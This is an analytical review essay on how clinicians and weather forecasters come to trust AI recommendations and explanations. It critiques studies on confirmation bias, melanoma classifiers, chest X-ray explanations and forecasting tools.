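In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024), mental-health professionals and students read a description of a patient, made a preliminary diagnosis, and then saw a recommendation about the patient's care from a mock AI system. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues report that participants rated the recommendation as more trustworthy, and were more likely to accept it, if it matched their diagnosis. Psychologists who rated their own expertise more highly were also more sceptical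 of recommendations that differed from their opinion. This could reflect confirmation bias, but a psychologist with real expertise also has good reason to be sceptical of a system that contradicts her. Acceptance was self-reported, so the study measured stated willingness more than actual reliance.

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate the harmful case they call false confirmation, in which the expert is wrong and the model agrees with her. They asked 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Pathologists routinely make such estimates by eye, and their answers vary a good deal. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with help from a real model, which gave its own percentage, marked the cells it had detected and showed one typical tumour cell and one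 typical normal cell. The model was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

The main analysis covered only cases in which the final estimate was wrong by more than five percentage points and the expert and the model had erred in the same direction. For each additional point between an expert's first estimate and the model's, her final estimate was 0.61 points further from the model's. A pathologist with no preference for agreement would produce the same result if she always moved 39% of the way from her own estimate to the model's, so the result does not by itself show bias. For example, if her first estimate was 40% and the model's was 60%, her final estimate would be 47.8%, or 12.2 points from the model's. If the model's estimate was 50%, her final estimate would be 43.9%, or 6.1 points away.

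Rosbach and colleagues recognized this problem and also estimated how much weight the experts gave to the model's figure and to their own first estimate. When the two were within 15 points of each other, the model's figure received a weight of 0.60 and the expert's 0.25. When the gap was larger, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. The experts appeared to rely on the model's figure mainly when it was close to their own.

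Much of this difference could come from how Rosbach and colleagues selected cases. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 30%, while the model's figure and the true value are both 60%. If she adopts the model's figure, her final estimate is right and the case is excluded, but if she settles on 35%, it stays in. The analysis therefore discarded many cases in which experts accepted advice that disagreed with them. But when the advice agreed with them, the analysis kept only cases in which the model was wrong, so experts who adopted its figure stayed in. A simpler measure, the share of the distance to the model's figure that experts moved, differed much less, at 0.55 when the model agreed with them and 0.49 when it didn't.

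Confidence differed more clearly. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts' average confidence in their wrong estimates was 3.87 when the model had agreed with them and 3.24 when it had not. The images may have differed here too, since an image on which a person and a model give similar answers may look clearer.

Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to make confirmation bias worse, because people in a hurry tend to go back to what they already believe. The experts had a ten-second countdown on half of the images. They relied on the model more with the countdown, moving 0.55 of the way towards its figure compared with 0.49 without it, but it mattered less whether the model agreed with them. Experts in a hurry may just accept the model's figure, whether or not it fits their own view.

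Two earlier studies that Rosbach and colleagues describe are closer to ordinary diagnosis. In one, doctors assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. When an AI system confirmed a wrong decision, almost none of them changed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors. The doctors would presumably have made most of these errors without the AI too, but the false confirmation removed a chance to correct them. In the other study, participants decided whether to admit or discharge cancer patients with COVID-19. They used the AI's explanations to justify decisions they had already made, and kept those decisions even when an explanation contradicted them.

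Röthlingshöfer and colleagues tested 81 laypeople in 2026. Each read descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and then heard an AI voice recommend the same diagnosis or a different one. Participants changed their answer in 45.7% of trials when the AI disagreed with them and in 1.2% when it agreed. The difference is unsurprising, since people have no reason to abandon a diagnosis that has just been supported, but 45.7% is high for people said to show confirmation bias. Their confidence rose after agreement and barely changed after disagreement. This looks like one-sided updating, but after disagreement many participants were rating their confidence in a new diagnosis that the AI had recommended.

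Experts also defer to AI more often than confirmation bias alone would predict. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments and adopted its diagnosis in 79% of those cases. Professors did so less often, in 66%, but they were right in only 42% of the cases where they rejected the AI's recommendation. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus (a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer), found more resistance. In 16% of cases, examiners disregarded a correct suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis.

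Agreement between a clinician and a language model can also mislead because the model may have received the clinician's opinion first. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial in which some clinicians entered their three most likely diagnoses before the AI gave its own. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI repeated all three diagnoses in 48%. In 29 matched cases where it answered independently, its list contained all three of the clinician's in only 3%. A clinician who takes the repeated list as a second opinion is partly getting her own opinion back. Nearly all participants in both versions of the trial said that the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence.

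### When do clinicians ask for reasons?

If experts looked closely at every explanation, agreement with the model would do less harm, because they might notice when it had reached their diagnosis for a bad reason. *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on when clinicians look at explanations. Between March and September 2025, the researchers interviewed 16 HIV care providers at a health system in South Carolina, including physicians, nurses, pharmacists and social workers. The participants tried a prototype that showed a patient's risk of viral failure, meaning that treatment no longer keeps the virus suppressed, and listed the factors that contributed most to the prediction.

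The clinicians immediately looked for the two measurements they normally use: the amount of virus in the blood and the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV attacks. One said she went straight to them "because that's what I'm used to". According to Wu and colleagues, clinicians' trust in a prediction depended on whether the system showed the variables they already use to assess risk, including social ones such as homelessness and health insurance. This preference for plausibility is well founded, because the amount of virus in the blood is direct evidence of whether treatment is working. A system that left it out would deserve suspicion.

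One clinician said that if the prediction matched her own sense of a patient, she probably wouldn't click for an explanation. If the prediction was "high risk" where she would have said moderate or low, she might. Wu and colleagues conclude that clinicians find explanations unnecessary when the AI's prediction matches their judgment and essential when it doesn't. But that clinician is the only one they quote in support, and others wanted explanations for different reasons. One hoped to learn which part of a patient's risk she could reduce. If half of it came from a lack of transport, she would fix that first. Another said she would trust the number more if she understood how the system had calculated it.

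The study cannot show how well any of these habits work. The prototype was a static mock-up with invented patients, and Wu and colleagues told participants that the risk levels were not real predictions, so there were no errors to catch. But the habit that the one clinician described would be a problem if it is common. She would examine the model's reasons when it disagreed with her and skip them when it agreed, even though she and the model could both be wrong. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI assisted CRDM*, a guide for the National Health Service, warns of this pattern. It also describes the opposite fault, "rejection bias", which is dismissing advice without due consideration because it contradicts the clinician's intuition.

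*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* describes something similar among clinicians deciding whether to give patients fluids or drugs that raise blood pressure. When they agreed with an AI, they most often found that it supported a plan they already had, which could make them more confident in that plan. Less often, a clinician without a plan adopted the AI's.

Clinicians who do examine a model's reasons usually compare them with their own. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, gave 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians a system that charts a patient's risk over time and lists the factors behind it. The clinicians kept checking the system's reasoning against their own understanding of the patient, and the senior ones did so more actively. Disagreement did not necessarily damage their trust. When the system presented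 plausible evidence, they often reconsidered the case. They were more confident with the system than without it, but their diagnoses were about as accurate. The study may have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy.

### When knowledge helps people resist wrong advice

Comparing a model's reasons with what one knows can also protect people from bad advice. In *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* (Dikmen and Burns, 2022), non-experts invested money in a simulation of peer-to-peer lending, where individuals lend directly to each other, with advice from an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Some participants also received information that experienced decision-makers had identified as important, including why a given factor matters for a loan. These participants followed the assistant less when it was wrong and reported less trust in it, but they did not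 earn more overall.

Dikmen's thesis from the same year, *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes an investing experiment with 60 participants that may be the same one. It also found that people with domain knowledge relied less on the AI when it was wrong. But it reports better task performance and only a limited effect on how participants saw the AI, while the article reports the reverse on both counts. Reduced reliance on wrong advice is the finding to take from this work, since both sources report it. Whether it led to better investments is uncertain.

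Ford and Keane (2022) found similar evidence when they compared familiar and unfamiliar material. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, they showed 96 English speakers a network's readings of handwritten digits, some in ordinary numerals and some in the numerals of Kannada, a language of southern India. Each reading came with three similar examples from the training data as an explanation. Even with these explanations and a reference picture of each Kannada numeral, participants had more difficulty telling correct readings from errors in Kannada than in ordinary numerals.

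People who know a subject can still be swayed by a persuasive explanation. In earlier experiments that Ford and Keane describe, people who saw such examples judged the network's misreadings of ordinary digits to be less wrong than people who saw no explanation did, although they still recognized the misreadings as errors. Similarly, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two 2026 studies in which people often found a language model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even when the answer was incorrect. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from clinical research that almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily making them better at telling good advice from bad.

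These results are compatible with those of Han and colleagues because the two kinds of experiment test different uses of knowledge. Someone who understands lending can tell that a loan is a bad risk, and someone who grew up with a set of numerals can see that the network has misread a 5. In both cases, their knowledge helps them judge the output directly. A doctor's knowledge of X-rays also helps her recognize a wrong diagnosis, but not an unfaithful heatmap.

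Seeing a model's errors can also help experts judge it, though the order of the errors matters. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, had people review an image classifier's outputs and explanations. The classifier's accuracy was the same for everyone, but some participants saw most of the errors early and others saw them late. Domain experts who saw correct outputs first later adjusted their trust to what they observed. Experts who saw the errors first formed a lasting bad impression. Novices overestimated the classifier's accuracy despite seeing its repeated mistakes.

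Explanations that conflict with an expert's own reasoning may be more useful than those that match it. In the two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts made predictions with money at stake and could hand any of them over to an AI. Experts who first received an explanation of the AI's general logic became better at judging their own ability to do the task, handed over more predictions and chose better which ones to hand over. This happened mainly when the explanation showed them that the AI's logic differed from their own.

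## What happened when clinicians were given reasons in their own vocabulary?

Han and colleagues worked with fictional models and hand-drawn maps. In 2022, Chanda and colleagues ran a test closer to clinical practice, using their own working skin classifier. They compared the judgements clinicians made when the classifier provided explanations in clinical terms with those they made when it provided none, and published the results in January 2024.

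### The melanoma study

Fourteen board-certified dermatologists annotated 3,611 images of 1,981 biopsied lesions to teach the classifier its vocabulary. They knew each diagnosis and had to justify it by choosing features from a fixed list and outlining them on the image. One dermatologist annotated every image, and the others annotated 200 to 300 lesions each. During training, the researchers penalized the network for missing features and for saliency maps that differed from the dermatologists' outlines. They wanted its explanations to look like a dermatologist's, and accepted that it might therefore miss patterns that people do not notice.

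The 116 clinicians who completed the study were 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 residents and a nurse consultant. Each assessed 14 lesions, half of them melanomas, with one lesion repeated. In the first phase they diagnosed the lesions without help, chose the features that supported each diagnosis from the same fixed list, and outlined them. In the second phase they saw the classifier's diagnosis, and in the third they also saw its features and outlines. At least two weeks separated the phases, and nobody told the clinicians that the lesions were the same. Seven joined from a pilot study and had not seen these lesions in the first phase, so comparisons with that phase cover the other 109.

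Knowing the classifier's diagnosis raised the clinicians' balanced accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, a clear improvement. Adding the reasons did much less.

| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and reasons | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% | No |
| Agreement with the classifier | 77.1% | 79.5% | Yes |
| Agreement when the classifier was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% | No |
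| Confidence in own diagnosis (1–10) | about 7.5 | about 7.8 | Yes |
| Trust in the classifier's diagnosis (1–10) | about 6.7 | about 7.0 | Yes |

Even with the reasons, the clinicians were less accurate than the classifier alone, which scored 81% on the set of test images that included the lesions they saw.

There were only two possible diagnoses, so a clinician who disagreed with a wrong output was right. Clinicians avoided 37% of the classifier's errors when shown no reasons and 32% when shown them. The difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 1 point better to 11 points worse, but there is no evidence here that the reasons helped clinicians notice errors. If the classifier was wrong about one lesion in five, agreement with its correct outputs would have risen by only about two points, which would explain why the extra agreement improved accuracy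 so little.

Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy (examining skin through a magnifying lens) tended to gain slightly more from the reasons. The group that rarely used dermoscopy was the most accurate when given the diagnosis alone, and its accuracy fell the most when it also saw the reasons. Reasons given in a profession's vocabulary may mainly help those who already use that vocabulary fluently.

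Chanda and colleagues report that the reasons raised confidence by 12.25% and trust by 17.52%. These percentages overstate the changes. The averages in the table, which combine figures the paper gives separately for certain and uncertain outputs, rose by about a quarter of a point each, or roughly 3.5%. The higher percentages probably come from averaging the percentage changes for each image. Suppose a clinician's trust goes from 2 to 4 on one lesion and from 4 to 2 on another. The changes are +100% and −50%, which average to +25%, although her average trust has not changed.

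Clinicians also made little use of the evidence labels, the only part of the explanation that should have lowered their trust. The system labeled each feature as having either "strong evidence" or only "some evidence". Average trust was 6.95 when at least one feature had strong evidence and 6.96 when none did.

The reasons also may not have caused the increases in trust and confidence, because everyone went through the phases in the same order. By the third phase, most clinicians were seeing each lesion for the third time and had already worked with the classifier's diagnoses. They had also practised with its list of features in the first phase, so the terms would have been familiar. The study had no control group that saw the diagnoses without reasons twice, which would have shown how much trust and confidence rise through repetition alone. Chanda and colleagues do not discuss this problem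 among the study's limitations.

### Matching reasons and matching answers

Because the clinicians had recorded their own reasons in the first phase, Chanda and colleagues could compare them with the classifier's. They used the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared features divided by the total length of the two lists. Suppose a dermatologist chooses grey patterns, white lines and polymorphous vessels, while the classifier lists grey patterns and black dots. They share one feature, and the lists have three and two entries, so the overlap is

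2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4.

Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0.

The average overlap between the features chosen by the classifier and those chosen by a clinician was 0.27, compared with 0.28 between two clinicians looking at the same lesion. Chanda and colleagues describe this as strong alignment, and the classifier did resemble a clinician about as much as another clinician would. But clinicians often chose different features from their shared vocabulary for the same lesion. The median overlap was close to zero in both comparisons, so in about half the pairs the two lists had practically nothing in common. Some of these pairs disagreed about the diagnosis and would naturally have chosen different features, but even when a clinician and the classifier both diagnosed melanoma, the overlap averaged only 0.46.

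Chanda and colleagues tested whether clinicians trusted the classifier more when its reasons matched theirs. To separate this from agreement about the diagnosis, they looked only at cases in which the clinician and the classifier had reached the same one. The correlation between overlap in reasons and trust was 0.087, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Overlap therefore accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how the trust ratings ranked.

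For melanomas the correlation was 0.23, still modest, and for moles it was −0.1. The mole result may come from a quirk in the training data, where one annotator had labelled most of the moles "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that looks like a melanoma. This label became the classifier's most common reason for calling something a mole, and many clinicians did not accept it. The melanoma result also needs some care because the paper reports 366 melanoma cases in one place and 567 in another, and only 366 fits the stated total.

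Chanda and colleagues checked whether overlap and trust both rise because some lesions are easy and everyone sees the same obvious signs. They correlated the same overlaps with trust in the second phase, when the clinicians had not yet seen any reasons, and found no significant correlation (−0.05). This suggests that seeing matching reasons did have some effect, though they do not report the check for melanomas alone.

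Trust was far more closely related to whether the clinician's diagnosis matched the classifier's than to whether reasons were given. Clinicians gave an average trust rating of 7.55 when the diagnoses matched and 4.8 when they did not. This 2.75-point gap is more than ten times the average increase after the reasons were added.

Part of the gap is almost inevitable because the clinicians gave their diagnosis and their trust rating after seeing the classifier's output, and a clinician who distrusted an output would tend to reject it. Low trust may therefore have caused disagreement as often as the reverse. A fairer comparison would group the ratings by the diagnoses that clinicians had made unaided in the first phase.

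The overlap score may also understate how much reasons matter. A dermatologist who listed only "grey patterns" might see "black dots or globules" in the classifier's explanation, look again and find them convincing. She would still count as having no overlap with the classifier. The study therefore shows that trust barely depended on whether the classifier's reasons matched the ones the clinician had written down, but it does not show how much trust depended on whether she found the classifier's reasons acceptable.

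### A second melanoma study

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find an improvement in accuracy. In their study, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 lesions after seeing the classifier's diagnosis, then diagnosed the same lesions at least two weeks later with its reasons as well. The researchers tracked the dermatologists' eye movements, using webcams for most of them. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant gain, but less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Among the 25 who wore a dedicated eye-tracking device, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, which was not significant by itself.

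Several changes could explain why this study found a gain when the first did not. The new classifier was more accurate, at 86.5% on its internal test set. It showed only the feature it was most confident about, whereas the first had sometimes shown a longer list that included weak evidence. The dermatologists also had less to do, because nobody asked them to rate their confidence or trust. The reasons again always came second, so repetition could also have contributed. Chanda and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, citing studies in which doctors were poor at recognizing medical images they had seen before. That is a reasonable answer to the worry about memory, but the dermatologists may still have become better at using the classifier's diagnoses.

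The researchers also changed the link between the diagnosis and the reasons. The first classifier derived its diagnosis from its features by a fixed rule. The second has separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features so that it can learn from images without annotations. Both outputs use the same underlying network, but the diagnosis no longer follows from the listed features. An explanation could therefore name a feature that is present in the lesion but had no part in the diagnosis.

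The HIV clinician said she would examine a model's reasons mainly when it disagreed with her, and the eye-tracking results fit that habit. The dermatologists looked harder when their diagnosis differed from the classifier's, both with and without reasons. When they disagreed with it, their gaze settled on an average of 19.6 points without reasons and 22.7 with them, compared with 14.2 and 16.7 when they agreed. When the classifier was wrong, the reasons made no significant difference to how much they looked.

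### Written explanations of chest X-rays

A language model can write reasons in the style of a clinical report, whereas lists of features are short and fixed. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested such written explanations with 85 doctors and medical students who had some training in reading chest X-rays. Each participant judged 80 X-rays with an AI system's suggested finding, such as pneumonia. The suggestions came with no explanation, a saliency map, a written explanation, or both, for 20 X-rays each. The order of the four conditions was random, which avoids the main weakness of the melanoma studies. Participants believed they were using four different AI models, but the same image classifier produced all the suggestions. The researchers chose the cases so that 70% of the suggestions were correct.

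The text generator that wrote the explanations had learned from radiology reports, so it described the location, size and severity of a finding much as a radiologist would. Its input included the classifier's suggestion, and it wrote reasons to support that suggestion. If the classifier wrongly suggested pneumonia, the generator would tend to produce evidence for pneumonia. Jacovi and Goldberg described a similar danger in text generators trained on human explanations.

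The written explanations made participants more likely to agree with the system. They agreed with 67.3% of suggestions when given only a written explanation, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy was 6.2 percentage points lower with a written explanation than with a saliency map, and 7.3 points lower than with the two combined. When the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor, the same tendency to agree made them 6.6 points more accurate than with a map. Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions. Most of these comparisons were significant at the 0.05 threshold before correction for multiple tests.

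Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct. An explanation can be mostly correct even when the suggested finding is wrong. For example, it might accurately describe a shadow in the lower left lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. Such explanations did the most harm. When a wrong suggestion came with an explanation that was more correct than average, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the suggestion than when they saw no explanation. A doctor who compares the explanation with the X-ray may see that the description is accurate and fail to notice that it doesn't support the conclusion.

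The combination of text and map worked best when good explanations accompanied correct suggestions and poor ones accompanied errors. In these cases, accuracy was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation. When the quality of the explanation did not match the correctness of the advice, maps alone reduced accuracy by 4.9 points, and a doctor reading one X-ray cannot know which case applies.

Participants' preferences also didn't reflect what helped them. On average, they ranked the written explanations first and the saliency maps last, slightly below no explanation. They estimated that the model with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. Explanations in professional language can therefore make a model seem more accurate than saliency maps do. Kayser and colleagues did not record the doctors' own reasons, so we can't tell from the study whether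 explanations that matched those reasons were especially persuasive.

### Systems that clinicians can question

Clinicians in these studies could only read the explanations, but AICare, which Zhu and colleagues tested in nephrology and obstetrics, lets users select a laboratory value and see how it changed alongside the patient's predicted risk. The 16 participants, who included nurses and medical students as well as specialists, assessed five patients with AICare and five with a plain record of the same kind of data. Nine used AICare first and seven used it second, so the order of the tasks is less of a concern. But the comparison was with no AI, so any benefit could come from the predictions as much as from the explanations.

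With AICare, clinicians' average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5, a statistically significant increase. Accuracy also rose, from 62.5% to 72.5%, but that increase was not statistically significant. Zhu and colleagues could compare accuracy for only eight participants, all from one kidney department, who gave 25 correct answers out of 40 without AICare and 29 with it. Four extra correct answers are far too few to establish a real gain. The five senior clinicians gave six more correct answers with AICare and the three junior ones gave two fewer, but this difference could also be due to chance.

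The interviews are more informative about how clinicians reacted to implausible reasons. A chief physician distrusted the system when it gave a high weight to cystatin C, a marker of kidney function, in a context where she thought it did not belong. The weight could have been a flaw in the model or a pattern she did not know about. Another physician noticed that the written summary had flagged "digestive system disease" for a patient whose record had a zero in that field. This was a definite error, because she could check the summary against the record. But a separate language model writes AICare's summaries, so the error may reveal little about the risk prediction.

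A third doctor reacted differently to an unfamiliar reason. She usually watched albumin and potassium, but AICare emphasized sodium and parathyroid hormone. She said this had opened up her thinking and that such a discrepancy would send her to the medical literature. A familiar reason probably would not prompt her to check.

Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, observed clinicians trying a model for the first time. They interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen patients for an online therapy clinic in Denmark. The model uses questionnaire answers and background information to recommend treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or specific phobia. It combines the answers into scores that resemble the questionnaire totals the psychologists already use, then computes its recommendation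 from these scores and the background information. Its explanations are therefore more likely than most to reflect how the model reached its recommendation.

The psychologists thought aloud while trying the model on four invented patients. They had not seen how accurate it was in testing, yet their trust grew as they used it. One said, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", then acknowledged that they might both be wrong. Another saw no reason for distrust because everything fitted their own clinical judgement. Once the psychologists trusted the model, a disagreement made them pause and compare its reasoning with theirs, but it did not end their trust.

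This agreement was weak evidence that the model recommended the right treatment. It was trained on past patients and the treatments that the clinic's own psychologists had chosen for them. If training worked, the model would agree with these psychologists whether or not their choices had been best. Kelly and colleagues warn that early agreement may speed up reliance and encourage confirmation bias. They studied only five people, most of whom already used AI in their private lives and were fairly optimistic about it, so the study cannot show how common the pattern is.

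The explanations also helped with a case the psychologists found hard, an invented patient who had a specific phobia but low scores on all the questionnaires. Several psychologists had overlooked an answer in which the patient reported a phobia. The model's explanation pointed to that answer, and they could confirm it in the record immediately, without having to trust the model.

The clinicians were willing to let the model send clear cases on to an interview, but not to let it diagnose patients or turn them away. They objected that it could not read what patients had written in their own words, where the clinicians often found the most important information. Several wanted evidence that the model was valid before using it in practice.

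### What the reviews found

The individual studies vary so much that reviewers have mostly counted results instead of combining them into a single estimate. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, screened 778 records published before late March 2023 and found ten studies that met their criteria. Five reported that explanations increased clinicians' trust, three found no effect, and two found that trust could rise or fall depending on the explanation. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias.

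Counting five positive results overstates the evidence. Two of them rely on clinicians' opinions about what affects their trust, which may differ from what actually does. In one, researchers asked 295 physicians in Taiwan whether explanations increased their trust. In the other, Evans and colleagues (2022) showed pathologists saliency maps, without named features, and about 70% agreed that the explanations had increased their trust. A third study did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust.

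One of the larger studies in the review found almost the reverse of the first melanoma study, in which dermatologists' trust rose but their accuracy did not. Gaube and colleagues (2023) showed 223 physicians chest X-rays with and without annotations. The annotations had little or no effect on trust, but they made physicians without specialist training in radiology more accurate. Naiseh and colleagues (2023) gave 41 medical practitioners several types of explanation for chemotherapy recommendations. The explanations made the practitioners more inclined to accept the recommendations but did not help them identify incorrect ones.

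A larger and more recent review also found mixed results. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, covered 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, of which 53 dealt with explanations or ways of showing uncertainty. In 38 of these, the explanations improved understanding or accuracy. In 22, the format mattered, and some formats increased mental effort or led to overreliance. At least seven studies found both, since the two counts add up to 60. Strong and colleagues caution against treating these counts as estimates of benefit, because the studies differ in their tasks, designs and outcomes.

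The reviews also show how loosely researchers use the word "trust". Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 57 measured trust, and 41 of those relied mainly on participants' self-reports. In *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues (2025) found that only 15 of the 40 studies they reviewed defined trust explicitly, and no two used the same definition. In one of the 40, ear, nose and throat physicians consistently named agreement with expert analysis and with their own clinical judgement as what would make an AI system trustworthy to them.

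## What makes weather forecasters trust an AI forecast?

Weather forecasters usually learn much sooner than clinicians whether a model was right. If it predicts large hail for tomorrow afternoon, they will know by tomorrow evening. They routinely compare predictions with what happened, which they call verification, so they can judge a new model by its record as well as by whether its output makes sense to them.

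### Interviews with American forecasters

Cains, Wirz and colleagues interviewed 16 forecasters from different offices of the US National Weather Service between October 2021 and May 2022 for *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (2024). Half had served for 16 years or more. Each interview lasted about an hour and a half, and the forecaster spent most of it reviewing one of two prototypes they had never seen. Nine reviewed a neural network that estimates how likely a storm is to be a supercell (a rotating storm that often brings large hail), part of a line of storms, or disorganized. The other seven reviewed a model that estimates the probability of hail at least 2.54 cm across.

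The forecasters first saw a slide of background information that included a sample forecast, and rated the product's trustworthiness from 0 ("can't be trusted at all") to 10. They then read six notes about the product while thinking aloud, and sorted them by whether each one lowered, raised or did not change their trust. Finally, they rated the product again.

Thirteen forecasters gave a first rating, ranging from 2 to 8, and the other three said they didn't have enough information. Those who gave 3 or less also said they knew too little about the product or its performance. Forecasters who gave medium or high ratings said the product matched their conceptual model, or working picture of how the atmosphere behaves. Those who gave 7 or more also said it met a need. One who gave an 8 said the storm types fitted their conceptual model well, and added, "That's not to say if it didn't mesh it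 would be wrong."

These forecasters were judging the plausibility of the forecast itself, not of an explanation. This is a sensible use of expertise, because a forecaster knows which conditions tend to produce a line of storms. A forecast that puts one in a likely place is therefore some evidence that the model works, but weak evidence if the forecaster has seen only one or two cases. The ratings also match the reasons less closely than the summary suggests. Cains and colleagues illustrate the medium ratings by quoting a forecaster who still wanted to check the product against their own conceptual model, but another passage gives that forecaster's first rating as only 2.

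One of the six notes gave verification statistics. These included how many events the model had detected, how often it had raised a false alarm, and whether its probabilities were reliable, meaning that hail given a 30% chance occurs about 30% of the time. This note raised trust for 14 of the 16 forecasters and lowered it for none.

| Information in the note | Lowered trust | No effect | Raised trust |
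|---|---|---|---|
| Verification statistics | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| Modelling technique | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| Training | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Developers | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Interactive maps (storm type only) | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Input variables (hail only) | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Results using a different weather model's data (storm type only) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comparison with the official hail outlook (hail only) | 0 | 3 | 4 |

(The published counts for training add up to 14, not 16.)

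Almost every note raised trust, and the description of the modelling technique did nearly as well as verification, so the figure of 14 does not show that verification mattered most. The notes were also mostly favourable. Nobody reviewed a product with poor statistics, or one with good statistics and strange-looking forecasts. The interviews show that forecasters value both a good record and a forecast that makes sense, but they do not show which forecasters would follow if the two conflicted. Cains and colleagues suggest studying a related conflict, in which an explanation of the model's workings contradicts the forecaster's understanding of the physics.

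Expectations also affected how forecasters responded to the notes. The interactive maps raised trust partly because storms appeared where and when the forecasters expected them. Familiar input variables reassured five of the seven who reviewed the hail model. One forecaster noticed that the hail model did well on low-probability events, which models usually handle badly, and wondered whether they had misread the statistics. They had not, but they wanted more information before accepting the result.

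Most of what forecasters said they needed concerned testing. Before the interview, they rated 20 kinds of information or access as essential, useful or unnecessary. At least half considered seven of these essential both for learning a new product and for using it at work. The seven were comparing the product with observations, knowing when it fails, knowing how it verifies, knowing how that compares with other products, interacting with it, knowing its input variables, and seeing which inputs produced a given output. Knowing which information was most important to the model's output, for example from a heatmap, was not among them.

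Some forecasters wanted to understand how the model worked, especially at first. One said that understanding it would matter less once they trusted it. Another said that if a model performed well, they did not need to know how it produced its output. A third saw the storm model place a supercell behind the leading line of storms, where they would not have expected one. They wanted to look at the inputs to find out why. Similarly, the HIV clinician examined a model's reasons mainly when she disagreed with it.

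The final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, and most were 7 or higher, but the forecasters were not ready to rely on the products. One whose rating rose from 2 to 8 still wanted personal experience with the model before trusting it further. Another said that raising their trust would take multiple cases, not just one or two uses. Cains and colleagues conclude that forecasters build trust gradually, by watching how a product performs in their own area and in different kinds of weather. They did not observe this process, since the study ended with the interview and measured stated trust, not reliance.

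*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters’ Perceptions of AI/ML* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) combined these interviews with 13 others about coastal fog, the last of them in July 2023. Forecasters were tentatively open to AI, although some worried that it would replace them. The researchers had randomly chosen whether to describe each product as AI or as "new guidance". The AI label did not make forecasters think less of a product, and it made some more excited about it. Others cared little how a product was built as long as it proved accurate and helped them do their job.

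### Explanations for Korean forecasters

The American forecasters were told about the models in general, but not why a model had made a particular forecast. Kim, Choi and colleagues developed such explanations for a South Korean model that predicts rain up to six hours ahead from radar images (*Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*, 2025, first published in 2023). In meetings over about a year, the researchers found that forecasters wanted to know three things: how well the model performs in different kinds of rain, why it predicts that rain will develop or fade, and how certain its predictions are.

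To answer the first question, the researchers trained a classifier to sort radar images into rain types that forecasters often use, such as "isolated thunderstorm" or "monsoon front". The interface then shows how accurate the forecasting model has been on the rain type in the image. It uses forecasters' vocabulary to organize the model's track record, not to describe its reasoning. A forecaster can learn that the model does badly with isolated thunderstorms without assuming that it recognizes them. But the classifier has to be right, and the track record has to include enough cases. The model's best one-hour results were for inland cyclones, but the researchers had only 24 samples of that type.

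For the second question, Kim and colleagues used heatmaps of the radar image and interpreted three cases with help from experts. In one, moist air from the seas on both sides of the peninsula was converging and rising along a mountain range. The heatmap highlighted that area, which they write "seems to concur" with this process. But the model received only positions, dates and radar images of rain, with no direct measurements of wind or humidity. It may have responded to the shape or position of the rain, with the experts supplying the mechanism, much as the dermatologist supplied "grey patterns" when a saliency map showed her a location.

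Four forecasters compared three versions of the interface. They reported trusting the forecasts more when the interface included explanations than when it showed the forecasts alone. The record by rain type and the confidence estimates each seemed to increase trust somewhat. The forecasters found the heatmaps hard to understand, even though the researchers had chosen the method that did best in a deletion test of faithfulness. They thought they were unlikely to use the heatmaps or the confidence estimates at work, because both took too much effort to interpret and forecasters often have to decide quickly.

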